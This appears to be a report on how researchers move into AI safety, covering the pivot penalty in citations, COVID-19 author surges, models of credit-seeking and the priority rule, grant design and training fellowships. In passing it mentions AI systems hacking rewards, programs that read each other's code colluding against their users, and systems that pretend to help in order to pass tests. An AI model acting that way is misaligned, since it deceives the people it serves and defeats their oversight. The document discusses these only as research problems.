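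For example, a researcher's past citations might be split 0.8, 0.2 and 0 between three journals, on computer vision, statistics and AI safety. She now writes a paper with citations split 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. Multiplying the matching shares and adding the results gives 0.32 + 0.04 + 0 = 0.36. The lengths of the two lists, treated as vectors, are about 0.82 and 0.60, so the pivot size is 1 − 0.36 ÷ (0.82 × 0.60), or about 0.27. If she drops computer vision and splits her citations 0, 0.2 and 0.8, only statistics overlaps and the pivot size is about 0.94. She can therefore cite a good deal of safety research and still have a small pivot size, provided she keeps citing her old literature.

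Hill and colleagues applied this measure to 25.8 million papers from 1970 to 2015. They counted a paper as a hit if it was among the 5 per cent most cited in its field and year, and sorted the papers into 20 equal groups by pivot size. They did much the same for 1.7 million patents, using technology categories instead of journals.

| Outcome | Smallest moves | Largest moves |
|---|---|---|
| Papers in the top 5% by citations | 7.4% | 2.2% |
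| Citations compared with the average for the field and year | About 30% above | About 55% below |
| Average percentile by citations | 58th | 36th |
| Patents in the top 5% by citations | 8.0% | 3.8% |

Hill and colleagues call this fall the pivot penalty. It appeared in 93.5 per cent of the 153 fields with enough papers to test, and in most of them it grew steeper over the five decades. The figures for papers probably understate it, because they leave out unpublished work. Of the 1.07 million preprints from 2015 to 2018 that Hill and colleagues followed, nearly all of those with the smallest moves became published papers within five years, compared with about two-thirds of those with the largest moves.

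### What causes the penalty

Differences between researchers explain only about a quarter of the gap in hit rates between the smallest and largest moves, so the gap is not mainly due to weaker researchers moving more. Hill and colleagues compared each researcher's papers with that person's other work. According to *Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology* (2024), an earlier draft of the study, a researcher's smallest moves were 2.1 percentage points more likely to be hits than the rest of their work, and their largest moves were 1.8 points less likely. The gap is therefore 3.9 points, compared with 5.2 points in the raw figures.

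A newcomer might also write a good paper that few people cite because nobody in the field knows her. To test this, Hill and colleagues compared papers by the same person in the same journal, where the readers are much the same. The penalty shrank by 26 per cent, which suggests that reputation matters but that most of the problem lies in the work itself. They also found that papers from large moves tended to combine sources that researchers rarely cite together, but lacked the conventional mix of sources that most highly cited papers also have. These researchers seem to have had new ideas but a weak grasp of existing work in the field.

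Academica's *We must address the "pivot penalty" that affects researchers exploring new fields* reports that *Nature* responded to the study with an editorial saying that institutions should encourage and reward people who explore new fields. Rewards can make up for lost reputation and payments for lost time, but a newcomer still has to learn the subject.

Papers from small moves were three to seven times as likely as papers from large moves to pass each citation threshold that Hill and colleagues tried, from the top 10 per cent to the top 0.1 per cent. These data do not support the prediction of some theories of creativity that outsiders fail more often but also make more of the great discoveries.

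Researchers also choose when to move, and some may do so because their old work is going badly. Hill and colleagues therefore studied researchers who had an outside reason to move because a journal had retracted a paper they had built on. They compared 18,505 authors who had cited a retracted paper at least twice before its retraction, but had not written it, with similar authors who had cited other papers from the same journal and year. After the retraction, the affected authors' average pivot size rose by 0.037 relative to the comparison group, and their chance of a hit fell by 0.7 percentage points.

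This is good evidence that moving causes some of the penalty, but we can't infer from it how much. If the extra movement caused the whole fall, a move from 0 to 1 would, at the same rate, cut the chance of a hit by 19 percentage points, although only 5 per cent of all papers are hits. The retractions probably also harmed these authors in other ways, such as by casting doubt on results they still relied on.

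In The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), an unnamed referee said the draft paid too little attention to the benefits of changing subject. The referee also suggested other possible explanations for the penalty, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals prefer to publish.

### Who pays the penalty

Hill and colleagues looked for conditions that would remove the penalty and found none. Large teams and teams with new members produced more hits, but within each kind of team, larger moves still did worse. The penalty also held for papers with and without a grant, and for researchers at every career stage, including the first three years.

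The study leaves out anyone with fewer than five papers, which will include most new doctoral students. A student who starts in AI safety has no earlier subject to leave. The pivot penalty therefore applies to established computer scientists who move into the field. A university can avoid it by training students in AI safety from the start, although it then has to wait for them to finish.

The penalty probably also falls more heavily on occasional contributors than on people who move for good. Pivot size compares a paper with the researcher's work from the previous three years, so a researcher who moves to safety and stays there makes large moves only at first, while someone who writes a safety paper every four years makes one each time. She will remember some of what she learned last time, but in a fast-moving subject much of it will be out of date.

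### Mass entry during COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic led many researchers to change subject at once. Ioannidis, Salholz-Hillel and colleagues (2021), in *The rapid, massive growth of COVID-19 authors in the scientific literature*, counted 210,183 publications on the disease by August 2021, with 720,801 different authors. About half had already published at least five full papers. They came from all 174 subfields of science, and in 109 of these at least one in ten of the active, most highly cited researchers had written about COVID-19. The number of researchers publishing on COVID-19 grew far faster than the number publishing on HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis, Ebola, Zika or H1N1 influenza had.

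The difficulty of changing subject clearly does not stop researchers who have a strong enough reason, but the work they produce may be less reliable. Wicherts (2021) reports in *Fast Forward Science* that by mid-2020 about 2,500 publications on COVID-19 or the virus that causes it appeared each week in PubMed, a database of biomedical research, and asks whether governments could trust such hurried findings enough to base policies on them. Ioannidis and colleagues also saw signs that some authors were publishing at extraordinary rates.

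Hill and colleagues also used the pandemic to test the pivot penalty. The median pivot size of COVID-19 papers in 2020 was 0.82, compared with 0.60 for other papers that year. These papers had not had time to collect citations, so they judged each one by its journal, using the share of that journal's papers that had become hits in the previous 20 years. Papers with larger pivots again appeared in journals with lower hit rates. COVID-19 papers had on average 1.5 more authors than was usual in their fields, and more of these authors were working together for the first time, but this did not remove the penalty.

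However, there were more exceptions than usual. Among COVID-19 papers, larger moves did worse in only 59.5 per cent of the 111 fields with at least 20 such papers, compared with 89.5 per cent of fields for other papers from 2020. Chance could explain many of the exceptions, since some fields had few papers. The pandemic may also have made some distant skills useful. One researcher with a pivot size of 0.95 had been working on crime statistics and wrote in 2020 about the difficulty of forecasting the epidemic. They had also published on how viral processes spread through networks, so their mathematics may have changed less than their citations did.

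Many of these researchers worked on COVID-19 only temporarily. *Massive covidization and subsequent decovidization of the scientific literature*, by Ioannidis, Collins and colleagues, reports 718,660 COVID-19 publications by August 2024, with about two million authors. By then, COVID-19's share of the literature had peaked and fallen. AI safety may lose people in the same way, since most of the authors in Roytburg and Miller's collection had only one paper in it. A university that wants someone to work on one problem for ten years should not rely on researchers who join during a surge of interest.

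### Moves within computer science

These results apply less surely to computer science, where researchers publish mainly at conferences and publication databases treat each year's proceedings as a separate journal. A researcher who cites the 2018 NeurIPS proceedings in one paper and the 2020 proceedings in the next seems to have changed journals, although both are from the same conference. Hill and colleagues found ten fields in which larger moves went with more hits, and the three largest of these were distributed computing, computer hardware and a miscellaneous computing category. They suspect that conference publishing distorts the measure there. The computing fields larger than these three showed the usual penalty.

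Hill and colleagues also repeated the analysis with 154 fields instead of journals and still found a penalty. This avoids the problem with conferences, but the fields are too broad for our purpose. A researcher who moves from computer vision to the safety of language models might stay in the same field.

For many machine-learning researchers, moving into AI safety is probably a small change. Silva and Oduro found nearly all of their safety papers at general machine-learning and language conferences, whose papers these researchers already read. Someone who used to attack image classifiers can attack chatbots without learning a new field. Agent foundations would be a much bigger change for her, because it depends on logic and decision theory.

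Mathematicians are in the opposite position, since they may know the logic but have never trained a model. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, tries to make the move easier for them. He arranges safety problems by mathematical field, so that a logician or a probabilist can go straight to the problems in her field. He uses as little machine learning jargon as possible and explains what remains in a glossary. Each section ends with at least one open problem for mathematicians who have never worked on AI safety.

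One of these problems comes from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Suppose the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots will cooperate, even though each must first prove that the other will. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in logic by which a formal system that can prove "if S is provable, then S is true" can also prove S. Suppose S is the statement "both FairBots cooperate". If S is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes S true. The system can verify this reasoning, so by Löb's theorem it can prove S, and both programs cooperate.

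A real program cannot search for proofs forever. Critch showed that two FairBots still cooperate if each looks only at proofs up to a certain length, provided the limit is high enough. Levine asks mathematicians to work out how high the limit has to be. A logician could start on this problem without knowing how to train a neural network.

A mathematician would still need help to judge whether the answer makes anyone safer. As Levine points out, programs that can read each other's code might also collude against the people they work for. Christiano's advice to choose carefully what to work on applies to theorems too. Here a specialist has chosen and translated the problem, which is quicker than having every mathematician learn AI safety. The invitation dates only from September 2026, so it is too early to know how many mathematicians will accept it or how good their work will be.

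Mathematicians considering a move into AI safety may also worry about their standing among other mathematicians. Levine thinks that mathematicians have harmed their field by treating cryptography, statistics and other subjects as belonging to someone else, and hopes that they will not do the same with AI safety. A young mathematician who needs a permanent post might reasonably wait to see whether other mathematicians accept AI safety as part of the field before moving into it.

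Scott Aaronson, a theoretical computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, took leave from the University of Texas at Austin in 2022 to work on AI safety at OpenAI. In a lecture that November, he described his main project, a way to secretly mark text written by a language model. A language model writes by repeatedly picking the next word, or part of a word, at random according to probabilities it has calculated. In Aaronson's scheme, the model makes each pick using a secret key and the last few words. The picks look random to a reader, but anyone with the key can test whether the text came from the model.

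Cryptographers have long used functions whose output looks random to anyone without the key, so Aaronson could apply ideas he already knew. He also worked among specialists, and an OpenAI engineer built a working prototype. His case suggests that an expert can contribute quickly when the problem suits their existing skills and their colleagues have the skills the expert lacks. But few departments have such specialists, and one eminent researcher's experience is weak evidence about the average computer scientist.

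His project also illustrates a drawback of moving only to a nearby subject. Marking text helps to expose some kinds of misuse, such as passing off a chatbot's essay as one's own, but it does nothing about a system that understands its user and is not trying to help. If newcomers all choose the problems closest to what they know, they can switch easily, but problems unlike anyone's earlier work get little attention.

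### When an expensive move is worthwhile

A researcher who moves into AI safety can become less successful and still do more good. Hill and colleagues estimate that switching to a new field cuts the chance of a highly cited paper by about 40 per cent. If we take such papers as a rough measure of success, society gains from the switch whenever a success in safety is worth more than about 1.7 times a success in the old subject.

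Kohli and Christiano would estimate this ratio very differently. On Kohli's view, much ordinary machine learning already contributes to safety, so the ratio may be close to one and many researchers should stay where they are. Christiano expects little long-run benefit from the average piece of AI work, so for him the ratio could be high enough to justify even a very inefficient move, provided the researcher picks the right problem.

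Citations are also a poor measure of social value. A rarely cited safety paper can prevent serious harm if a single company reads it and fixes a fault. Hill and colleagues also looked at patents. In the draft, later patents were 43 per cent less likely to cite papers from the largest moves than papers from the smallest, and patents from the largest moves were worth 29 per cent less to the companies that owned them, judging by share prices. The penalty is therefore more than academic fashion, but these are measures of commercial value, and Christiano worries most about failures that do not stop a product from selling.

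A researcher who changes subject bears most of the burden herself, while other people get most of the benefit. So she may well stay in her old subject even when everyone else would gain if she moved.

### Whether AI tools lower the cost

AI systems can explain an unfamiliar literature, write code and help with proofs, so they might make it much easier to change subject. There is little direct evidence so far that researchers use them this way. FQxI's *Risky Business* describes a study of 41 million papers by James Evans of the University of Chicago and his colleagues. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who did not, and advanced faster in their careers, but AI tools favoured well-established fields over new ideas. If that is right, many researchers use the tools to do more of what they already do. However, the study covered science in general, and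 researchers who adopt AI may already have been more productive.

In August 2026 Anthropic published a study of automated alignment researchers, which are AI systems that do alignment research. The study reports that these systems mitigated ten failures. It also covers ideas from 28 human researchers on seven of the ten, but states that this was not a direct comparison between the people and the systems.

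Even a direct comparison would not settle how much a researcher loses by changing subject, because it would not show how well a newcomer does with help from an AI system. Finding out would require giving the same safety problems to newcomers and specialists, with and without AI tools. The tools reduce a newcomer's relative disadvantage only if they help newcomers more than specialists. If they help both groups equally, newcomers will produce more than before but will be just as far behind.

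AI systems could help specialists more than newcomers. If an AI system runs the experiments, people still have to choose the problem and check the result, and both require knowing the subject.

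## How credit and money move researchers

Even a researcher who could easily take up AI safety needs a reason to do so. Most scientists want recognition from their colleagues, which tends to bring jobs, grants and students. A computer scientist will hesitate to spend half a day a week on safety if neither her department nor her field rewards the work.

Philosophers have used simple mathematics to ask whether scientists who want credit end up working on the right problems. Economists have estimated how much money it takes to make a scientist change research direction. Both groups studied science in general or medical research, so their results need some adapting before they apply to AI safety.

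### How credit-seekers divide themselves

Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, imagines chemists who want to know the structure of an important molecule. They can study it with X-rays, or they can guess at structures and build models. Everyone agrees that a chemist has a better chance with X-rays, so they all use X-rays. If model-building is the only method that would have worked, nobody finds the answer. Each chemist chose sensibly, but the community would have done better if a few had tried the less promising method.

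Kitcher then imagines chemists who care only about winning a prize for the discovery. If a method works, everyone who used it has an equal chance of the prize, so each extra chemist using that method lowers the others' chances. Once enough chemists are using X-rays, an ambitious one may do better by building models, where she has few rivals. The selfish chemists can therefore spread themselves over both methods and be more likely to find the structure than the high-minded ones.

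In the simplest version of his model, the chance that n people succeed is:

chance of success = p × (1 − e^(−kn))

Here p is the chance of success with unlimited people, and k sets how quickly the chance rises as people join. Each new person adds less than the one before. If N people choose between two methods with the same k, the best number to put on the better method is N/2 + ln(p₁/p₂)/(2k). If people seek credit, about N × p₁/(p₁ + p₂) of them will choose that method, provided k is large and p₂ is not too small. The two numbers usually differ, so the desire for credit moves people toward the best split but doesn't always produce it.

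### Ten researchers and two problems

We can adapt this model to a choice between two problems. Suppose ten researchers can each work on either speed (making a chatbot answer faster) or honesty (finding out when a chatbot is misleading its user). Assume for now that the two solutions are equally valuable. The chance that n people solve the speed problem is 0.9(1 − 0.5ⁿ), and the chance that m people solve the honesty problem is 0.4(1 − 0.5ᵐ). One person alone has a 45 per cent chance on speed or a 20 per cent chance on honesty. Each extra person halves the remaining gap to the maximum, which is 90 per cent for speed and 40 per cent for honesty.

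If a group solves its problem, its members share the credit equally. A researcher's expected credit is therefore her group's chance of success divided by its size.

| People on speed | People on honesty | Expected number of problems solved | Expected credit for each person on speed | Expected credit for each person on honesty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.899 | 0.090 | – |
| 8 | 2 | 1.196 | 0.112 | 0.150 |
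| 7 | 3 | 1.243 | 0.128 | 0.117 |
| 6 | 4 | 1.261 | 0.148 | 0.094 |
| 5 | 5 | 1.259 | 0.174 | 0.078 |

The best split is six people on speed and four on honesty. But each person on honesty expects 0.094 of credit and could expect 0.128 by becoming the seventh person on speed, so one of them moves. The split then stays at seven and three, because anyone who switched next would expect less credit. Moving from honesty to speed would lower it from 0.117 to 0.112, and moving from speed to honesty would lower it from 0.128 to 0.094.

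The researchers choose badly because the credit they receive doesn't match the difference they make. The seventh person to work on speed gets a seventh of the credit, though the other six would very probably have solved the problem without her. She raises the chance of solving it by less than 1 percentage point. If she were instead the fourth person to work on honesty, she would raise the chance of solving that problem by 2.5 points.

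A funder or a university could correct this by making credit for the honesty problem worth more. If it is worth 50 per cent more, a fourth person moves to honesty, because she expects 0.141 there and 0.128 on speed, and the split returns to six and four. If it is worth twice as much, a fifth person moves as well, because she expects 0.155 on honesty and 0.148 on speed, and the split overshoots to five and five.

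The funder does not need to be very precise. Any increase between about 36 and 90 per cent gives the best split, and even the overshoot loses only 0.002 of a solved problem. Leaving credit unchanged loses 0.018. Both losses are far smaller than the 0.36 lost when all ten people work on speed. At least in this example, having somebody work on the neglected problem matters more than getting the split exactly right.

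That can be hard to arrange when a problem needs several people before anyone makes progress. Kitcher models this case with an S-shaped curve, on which the chance of success rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again as more people join. Suppose one person has a 6 per cent chance of solving the honesty problem, two have 20 per cent and three have 34 per cent. If all ten researchers work on speed, each has an expected credit of 0.09. Anyone who switched to honesty without the others would expect only 0.06, so everyone stays, even though three who switched together would each expect 0.11.

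Kitcher's remedy relies on heads of laboratories, who can bring their students with them when they change subject. This gives a university a reason to fill several of its ten posts at once in the same area, instead of spreading single specialists across departments.

Stubborn individuals can also keep research on a neglected problem going. In the 1920s and 1930s, physical calculations seemed to show that no force could move the continents, but the geologist Alexander du Toit and a few others went on developing the theory of continental drift. Kitcher thinks geology was better off for having them. He adds that loyalty, perseverance and devotion to a political cause can improve the division of labour. People who worry about the worst failures of AI may likewise keep safety research going, since they will work on it even when it brings them little credit.

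### Credit for being first

Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, asks why scientists give the credit for a discovery to whoever makes it first, however close the others were. Rubin and Schneider (2021), in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, explain that on his account of this priority rule, scientists earn credit for what they achieve, not for effort or talent, and only the first discovery counts as an achievement.

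Under the priority rule, a team that finishes a week late may get nothing for years of work. Strevens defends this seemingly harsh rule as a way to divide researchers among projects. A second discovery of the same fact usually adds little, so society gains little by rewarding it. A researcher has to consider both whether her project will succeed and whether a rival will succeed first, so more people join the promising projects, but not everyone does. If scientists earned credit for effort alone, they would have less reason to avoid a crowded project.

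This defence works for some safety research. Levine, for example, asked mathematicians how long a proof two programs must be able to search for in order to cooperate. Once someone has proved the answer, a second proof adds little. But suppose a team reports a training method that stops a chatbot from deceiving its users. A second team that tests the method and finds that it fails could save a company from relying on it. A second safeguard that works differently would also be valuable, in case the first one breaks.

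Romero (2017), in *Novelty versus Replicability*, makes a similar objection about science in general. He argues that Kitcher and Strevens assume findings will hold up when others repeat them, and that the priority rule discourages people from checking. This may be one reason Navaie found no independent replications in his small sample of alignment papers.

The priority rule also puts occasional contributors at a disadvantage. Someone who gives a problem half a day a week will probably lose a race against a specialist who works on it full time. If she wants credit, she should choose a problem that no specialist is working on, or one where her old subject gives her a head start.

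Rubin and Schneider raise a different problem, that the person who is first does not always get the credit. The economist Thomas Schelling is famous for a simple model of how neighbourhoods become segregated. James Sakoda had published a more general one slightly earlier, based on work he had done some twenty years before. Rubin and Schneider do not think anyone behaved badly. Researchers credited the person they had heard of, and more of them had heard of Schelling, who later wrote an accessible book about his ideas.

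One simulation used a network of 100 researchers, in which newcomers tended to form links with people who were already well connected. When two people made the same discovery, the better-connected one was more likely to get the credit because news of her work spread faster. In one version, a new group of researchers began to join a community that had consisted mainly of another, equally able group. Members of the established group won 42.3 per cent of the contests for credit between the groups, lost 16.7 per cent and tied the rest.

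Rubin and Schneider then let new researchers choose between two projects. They started with the best split, 70 people on one project and 30 on the other, but the community soon moved away from it. People went where researchers like them had been getting credit, even if they would have been more useful elsewhere.

A simulation can show only that this might happen. If it happens in AI safety, a computer scientist who knows few specialists will expect less credit than a specialist for the same result, and may prefer to stay in a field where people know her. Funders could reduce this disadvantage by paying for newcomers to visit established safety groups, which would also help the newcomers learn.

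### Switching costs, skill and harm

The example of ten researchers assumes that a researcher loses nothing by changing subject. When credit for honesty is worth 50 per cent more, the person who moves gains only about 10 per cent, so even a small loss from switching would keep her working on speed. If moving cut her expected credit by 40 per cent, the fall Hill and colleagues estimate in the chance of a highly cited paper, credit for honesty would have to be worth about 2.3 times as much to make her move. Kitcher mentions that the difficulty of retraining may interfere with how scientists divide themselves between fields, but he leaves it out of his formulas.

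The example also treats the ten researchers as interchangeable, but the right logician might do more for the honesty problem than three people who are good at making software faster. Extra credit draws more people to a problem without selecting those who would be best at it. It may even attract researchers whose old work is going badly, since they have the least to lose by switching.

Perhaps the most important assumption is that the two solutions are equally valuable. Christiano might say that the average advance in speed mostly makes things happen sooner. If solving the speed problem is worth only half as much as solving the honesty problem, the best split is five and five, and the funder who doubled the credit for honesty was right. If solving it would do more harm than good, nobody should work on it, but the researchers would still settle at seven and three if their colleagues kept admiring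 faster chatbots. A funder therefore has to decide what ordinary AI research is worth before deciding how hard to pull people away from it. Kohli and Christiano would judge that worth very differently.

### What it takes to redirect a scientist

*The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) estimates how much money it takes to change what scientists work on, using data from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research. Scientists usually propose their own projects to the NIH, but it also issues calls for proposals on particular topics, such as brain tumours in children. In a summary of his work for a London School of Economics blog, Myers says that each call sets aside roughly $2 million to $3 million. One purpose of these calls, according to an NIH institute director whom Myers quotes, is to open up neglected fields, which is also a purpose of safety funding.

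Myers first measured how similar each call was to a scientist's past publications. He used an algorithm designed to find related articles in PubMed. It works as follows:

similarity of a and b = the sum, over all topics, of (weight of the topic in a) × (weight of the topic in b)

A topic gets more weight if a document mentions it often, and less if it is common in the literature. Two papers that both mention the Zika virus are probably similar, while two that both mention cells may not be. The weight is proportional to the square root of the topic's rarity. Because the algorithm multiplies the topic's weights in the two papers, a shared topic a hundred times rarer counts a hundred times as much, other things being equal.

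He then looked at who applied. His data covered about 20 million pairs, each made up of one scientist and one call, and scientists applied in only about 5 cases in 10,000. His model has roughly this form:

chance of applying = a × similarity + b × money available + c × expected number of competitors + other factors

The ratio b/a is how much similarity to past work a scientist would give up for an extra dollar. If scientists readily apply to funding calls close to their past work but barely respond to larger sums, the ratio is small and changing their direction is expensive.

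Myers could see how many scientists applied to each call, but not how many competitors each applicant had expected. Using the actual number could make scientists seem to like competition, because a call that is attractive for some unrecorded reason will attract many applicants. Myers therefore predicted each scientist's chance of applying from the details of the call and its similarity to their work. He then estimated the competition each scientist expected by adding up everyone else's chances.

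How closely a funding call matched a scientist's existing work mattered much more than the money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1 per cent of scientists whose work was most similar to a call had about 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile. Myers estimates that a scientist would expect roughly $4 million to change their research by 30 per cent, which is more than the NIH's common grants provide.

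Scientists valued one standard deviation of similarity to their existing work about as much as a fourfold increase in expected funding, even though one standard deviation is a modest change. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. The scientist's next project might be, for example, a dengue vaccine for monkeys, a vaccine against a monkey virus related to HIV, or a way to track genetic changes in viruses. These three projects are one standard deviation apart in similarity, although an outsider might think they all belong to the same subject.

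The estimate may be too high. Myers assumes that scientists see every funding call, but they are probably more likely to notice those in their own area. If so, some scientists who seem unwilling to change just didn't see the call. The $4 million is also money for research, not a personal payment.

Winning one of these grants did change scientists' work. Myers compared applicants with proposals of equal quality whose chances of funding differed because of unrelated limits on the NIH's budget. The winners published more, and their papers were closer to the topic of the call, but both effects faded after four to five years. A university that hires a specialist for a whole career may therefore get longer-lasting work on a topic than a single grant produces.

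Targeted calls can still be good value, because Myers found that they seemed to attract more productive scientists. The extra research may more than make up for the higher cost of each change of direction. However, productivity here is measured by publications, and scientists can publish many papers without making progress on a neglected problem.

Myers and Tham also found, in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023), that a grant may matter mainly through the people it attracts. They offered hypothetical grants to a representative sample of professors at large US research universities and asked how each grant would change their research. Making a grant 15 to 30 per cent larger or longer changed the chance that a professor would choose a given research strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points. Longer grants made only tenured professors more willing to take risks.

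Larger grants also made professors more likely to expand their existing work, while smaller ones made them more likely to explore. A funder that gives a famous laboratory a very large grant for AI safety could therefore pay for more of what the laboratory already does. However, the professors surveyed had not chosen to apply for a grant on a particular topic, and those who had would probably be more willing to change what they work on.

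### Grants for AI safety

In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research through the Future of Life Institute, a think tank. *The AI Wars* (Conn, 2015), written for the institute's website, describes that year. If redirecting each scientist cost $4 million, the gift would have redirected two or three.

That is probably far too pessimistic. A single piece of equipment in a medical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, as Myers notes, whereas a machine-learning researcher who moves into safety can keep using the same kind of computers. Some computer scientists also wanted to work on safety already and lacked only the money. Funders can pay for their research without having to persuade them to work on safety.

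Other researchers would have been very expensive to redirect. According to Conn, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travelling to Alpha Centauri. He was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI but did not want to work on it himself. A funder would have wasted money trying to persuade him when it could support people who had already decided to work on AI safety.

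Conn reports that few AI researchers were worried about safety at the start of 2015, and that by December most accepted that it was better to think about it early. But there was also a major safety conference that year, along with two open letters and growing interest in Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, so we can't credit the change to Musk's money alone. To find out what the grants achieved, we would have to compare recipients with applicants who narrowly missed out, and see how many in each group were still working on safety several years later. Counting papers published during the grants would not be enough, given how quickly the effects faded at the NIH.

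The US National Science Foundation later started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems with the philanthropic funders Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. It issued calls in 2023 and 2024 for rigorous work on the safety of autonomous systems that learn. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), a report on a workshop for the programme's researchers, indicates that most of those funded had started out in control theory, formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that a system meets its requirements) or the study of computers that control physical equipment.

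This fits Myers's finding that scientists prefer funding calls close to their past work. A control engineer may have spent years proving that a drone will never hit the ceiling. If a neural network now steers the drone, she faces a harder version of the same problem, but she already knows what a proof of safety should look like. The programme probably got useful work from people like her without paying for a large change of direction.

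The drawback is that the wording of a funding call largely determines who applies. A call for guarantees about autonomous systems will attract people who prove guarantees, but is less likely to attract someone who could find out why a chatbot flatters its user. The workshop's organisers saw that their group was too narrow and invited specialists in machine-learning theory and language processing. A funder could bring in other fields earlier, by asking their researchers what they would apply for before it writes the call.

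*Science of Safe AI* argues that governments should fund academic research on safety because companies struggle to profit from it and so give it less priority. The people making this argument would benefit from the funding, but Critch reasoned in much the same way about areas other than robustness.

Myers also points out that hardly any major funder pays scientists just to change the focus of their laboratories. Grants nearly always pay for research and publications, so a newcomer has to learn the subject in her own time or take time from a project that somebody else is paying for. A safety funder could instead give a computer scientist six months' salary to study, work with specialists and write a plan. It should expect few papers from her at first, and might get none if she decides the subject doesn't suit her.

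### Competition from companies

Safety funders compete with companies that pay for capability research. In the example of ten researchers, suppose companies double the value of success on the speed problem through pay, computing power or better jobs. If the reward for success on honesty stays the same, nine researchers end up working on speed and one on honesty. Tripling that reward would restore the split of six on speed and four on honesty. Without the companies, a 50 per cent increase was enough.

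The sums can be very unequal. Musk's gift was $10 million, and Conn reports that OpenAI launched later the same year with $1 billion. This is not exactly a comparison between safety and capability, since Conn expected OpenAI to let leading researchers work on safety too. Even so, a machine-learning researcher looking for a job in December 2015 would have noticed that one new employer had a hundred times as much money as the grant programme.

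A company can raise a researcher's own income, whereas a $1 million research grant to a professor mostly pays for students, staff and computers. Grants therefore compete poorly with high salaries, although a grant may be worth more to someone who wants to choose her own problems.

Safety funders have two advantages. The first few people on a neglected problem do the most good, so a funder can achieve a lot without supporting as many researchers as companies employ. Some people will also accept lower pay because they care about the problem, but relying on them limits safety research to people who share that concern and can afford to earn less.

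### Prizes, benchmarks and hiring criteria

A prize increases the credit for solving a problem, and the sponsor pays only after someone succeeds. The sponsor does not have to guess who that will be, which helps when the best idea could come from an unknown mathematician. However, entrants take all the risk, so a prize appeals most to people who already have a salary and need little time to learn the subject. A researcher from a distant field may decide that the chance of winning is not worth a year of study.

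A prize also needs a result that judges can recognise. Kitcher assumes that everyone can tell whether an answer is correct, and most arguments that credit guides scientists well depend on the same assumption. It holds for Levine's problem about the length of proofs, but may not hold when researchers ask whether a system that behaves well in tests is really trying to help its user, because a system that was only pretending might pass the same tests. If researchers follow credit, they will tend to choose safety problems whose answers are easy to check, even when other problems matter more.

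Benchmarks, standard tests that score each system, have a similar effect. They help newcomers because someone has already chosen the problem and decided how to measure progress. A student can raise the score by a few points, publish the result and get credit from strangers. *Science of Safe AI* recommends benchmarks or competitions that cover many kinds of safety problem, so that researchers from different fields can share ideas more easily.

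Researchers may improve the score without making anything safer, much as AI systems do when they hack their rewards. The workshop report gives an example of how a convenient measure can narrow a subject. Researchers who attack image classifiers often limit themselves to tiny changes that are easy to define mathematically, while a camera on the road has to deal with rain and fog. A defence could do very well against the mathematical attacks and still fail in bad weather. Changing the tests regularly and keeping some of them secret would help, but that work may earn researchers less credit than setting a new record.

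Hiring and promotion criteria influence more people than prizes do. Ten jobs in AI safety can influence a hundred students, because everyone who hopes to get one has to build a suitable record before applying. The effect is probably strongest on people without permanent jobs. A tenured professor can ignore the criteria, although she may still follow them to help her students find work.

Hiring criteria can also work against the people a university wants to attract. Because of the pivot penalty, a committee that counts citations will tend to reject someone who has recently moved into safety. One that counts papers with "safety" in the title will encourage applicants to relabel what they already do. A committee would do better to read two or three papers closely and ask an outside specialist what each one adds. It should also give credit for replications and failed attempts to reproduce a result,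 because the priority rule gives them so little.

The university could do something similar for the hundred computer scientists who spend half a day a week on safety. If promotion depends only on papers in their main subject, they lose a tenth of their research time and get nothing for it, and many will stop. Counting a careful test of a colleague's model towards promotion would require very little of the university, and would reward work that someone can finish in half a day a week.

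## How specialists are trained and hired

A university needs applicants who can do safety work, however well it rewards that work. Few people experienced enough for one of its ten posts studied AI safety as students, because the field was tiny then. Many researchers have instead learned the subject through short courses and fellowships outside universities.

### From a first course to a fellowship

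A software engineer who becomes worried about AI and wants to do research on it could start in the evenings with an online course from BlueDot, a training organisation. *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026) lists BlueDot's courses among the ways in for people with no contacts at an AI company. She might then apply to ARENA, a bootcamp in London for engineers moving into alignment work. Applicants need to know Python and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. ARENA publishes its curriculum, so she can work through it on her own if she doesn't get a place.

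She then has to show that she can do research, usually through a project with a mentor, an experienced researcher who helps her choose a problem and criticises her results. Some mentored programmes are part-time and remote, so she could try one before leaving her job. The table compares ARENA with several full-time programmes. Its details come from Larkin, except those about the support at MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security), which come from MATS itself.

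| Programme | Length | What participants do | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARENA | 4–5 weeks | Learn technical skills | Travel, accommodation and meals |
| LASR Labs | 13 weeks | Take a project from idea to publication in a small team | £15,000, food, office space and travel support |
| MATS | 12 weeks, with an optional 6–12 months more | Do research with a mentor | $19,200, housing, food and $24,000 for computing |
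| Astra Fellowship | 5 months | Move into full-time safety work or start an organisation | $8,400 a month |
| MATS Residency | 6–24 months | Pursue their own research agenda | $155,000–$285,000 a year |

Most applicants to AI safety training programmes are rejected. Larkin cites a guide from May 2026 that put acceptance at 3 to 10 per cent for selective full-time programmes and closer to 20 per cent for part-time remote ones. Anthropic's fellowship accepted about 1.6 per cent of more than 2,000 applicants, or a little over 30 people.

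### How MATS chooses its fellows

MATS, the largest of these programmes, places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors in each cohort. Many of the mentors work at AI companies or non-profit research groups. Each fellow's stipend and computing budget total $43,200, or about $5.2 million for 120 fellows, excluding what MATS spends on housing, food and staff.

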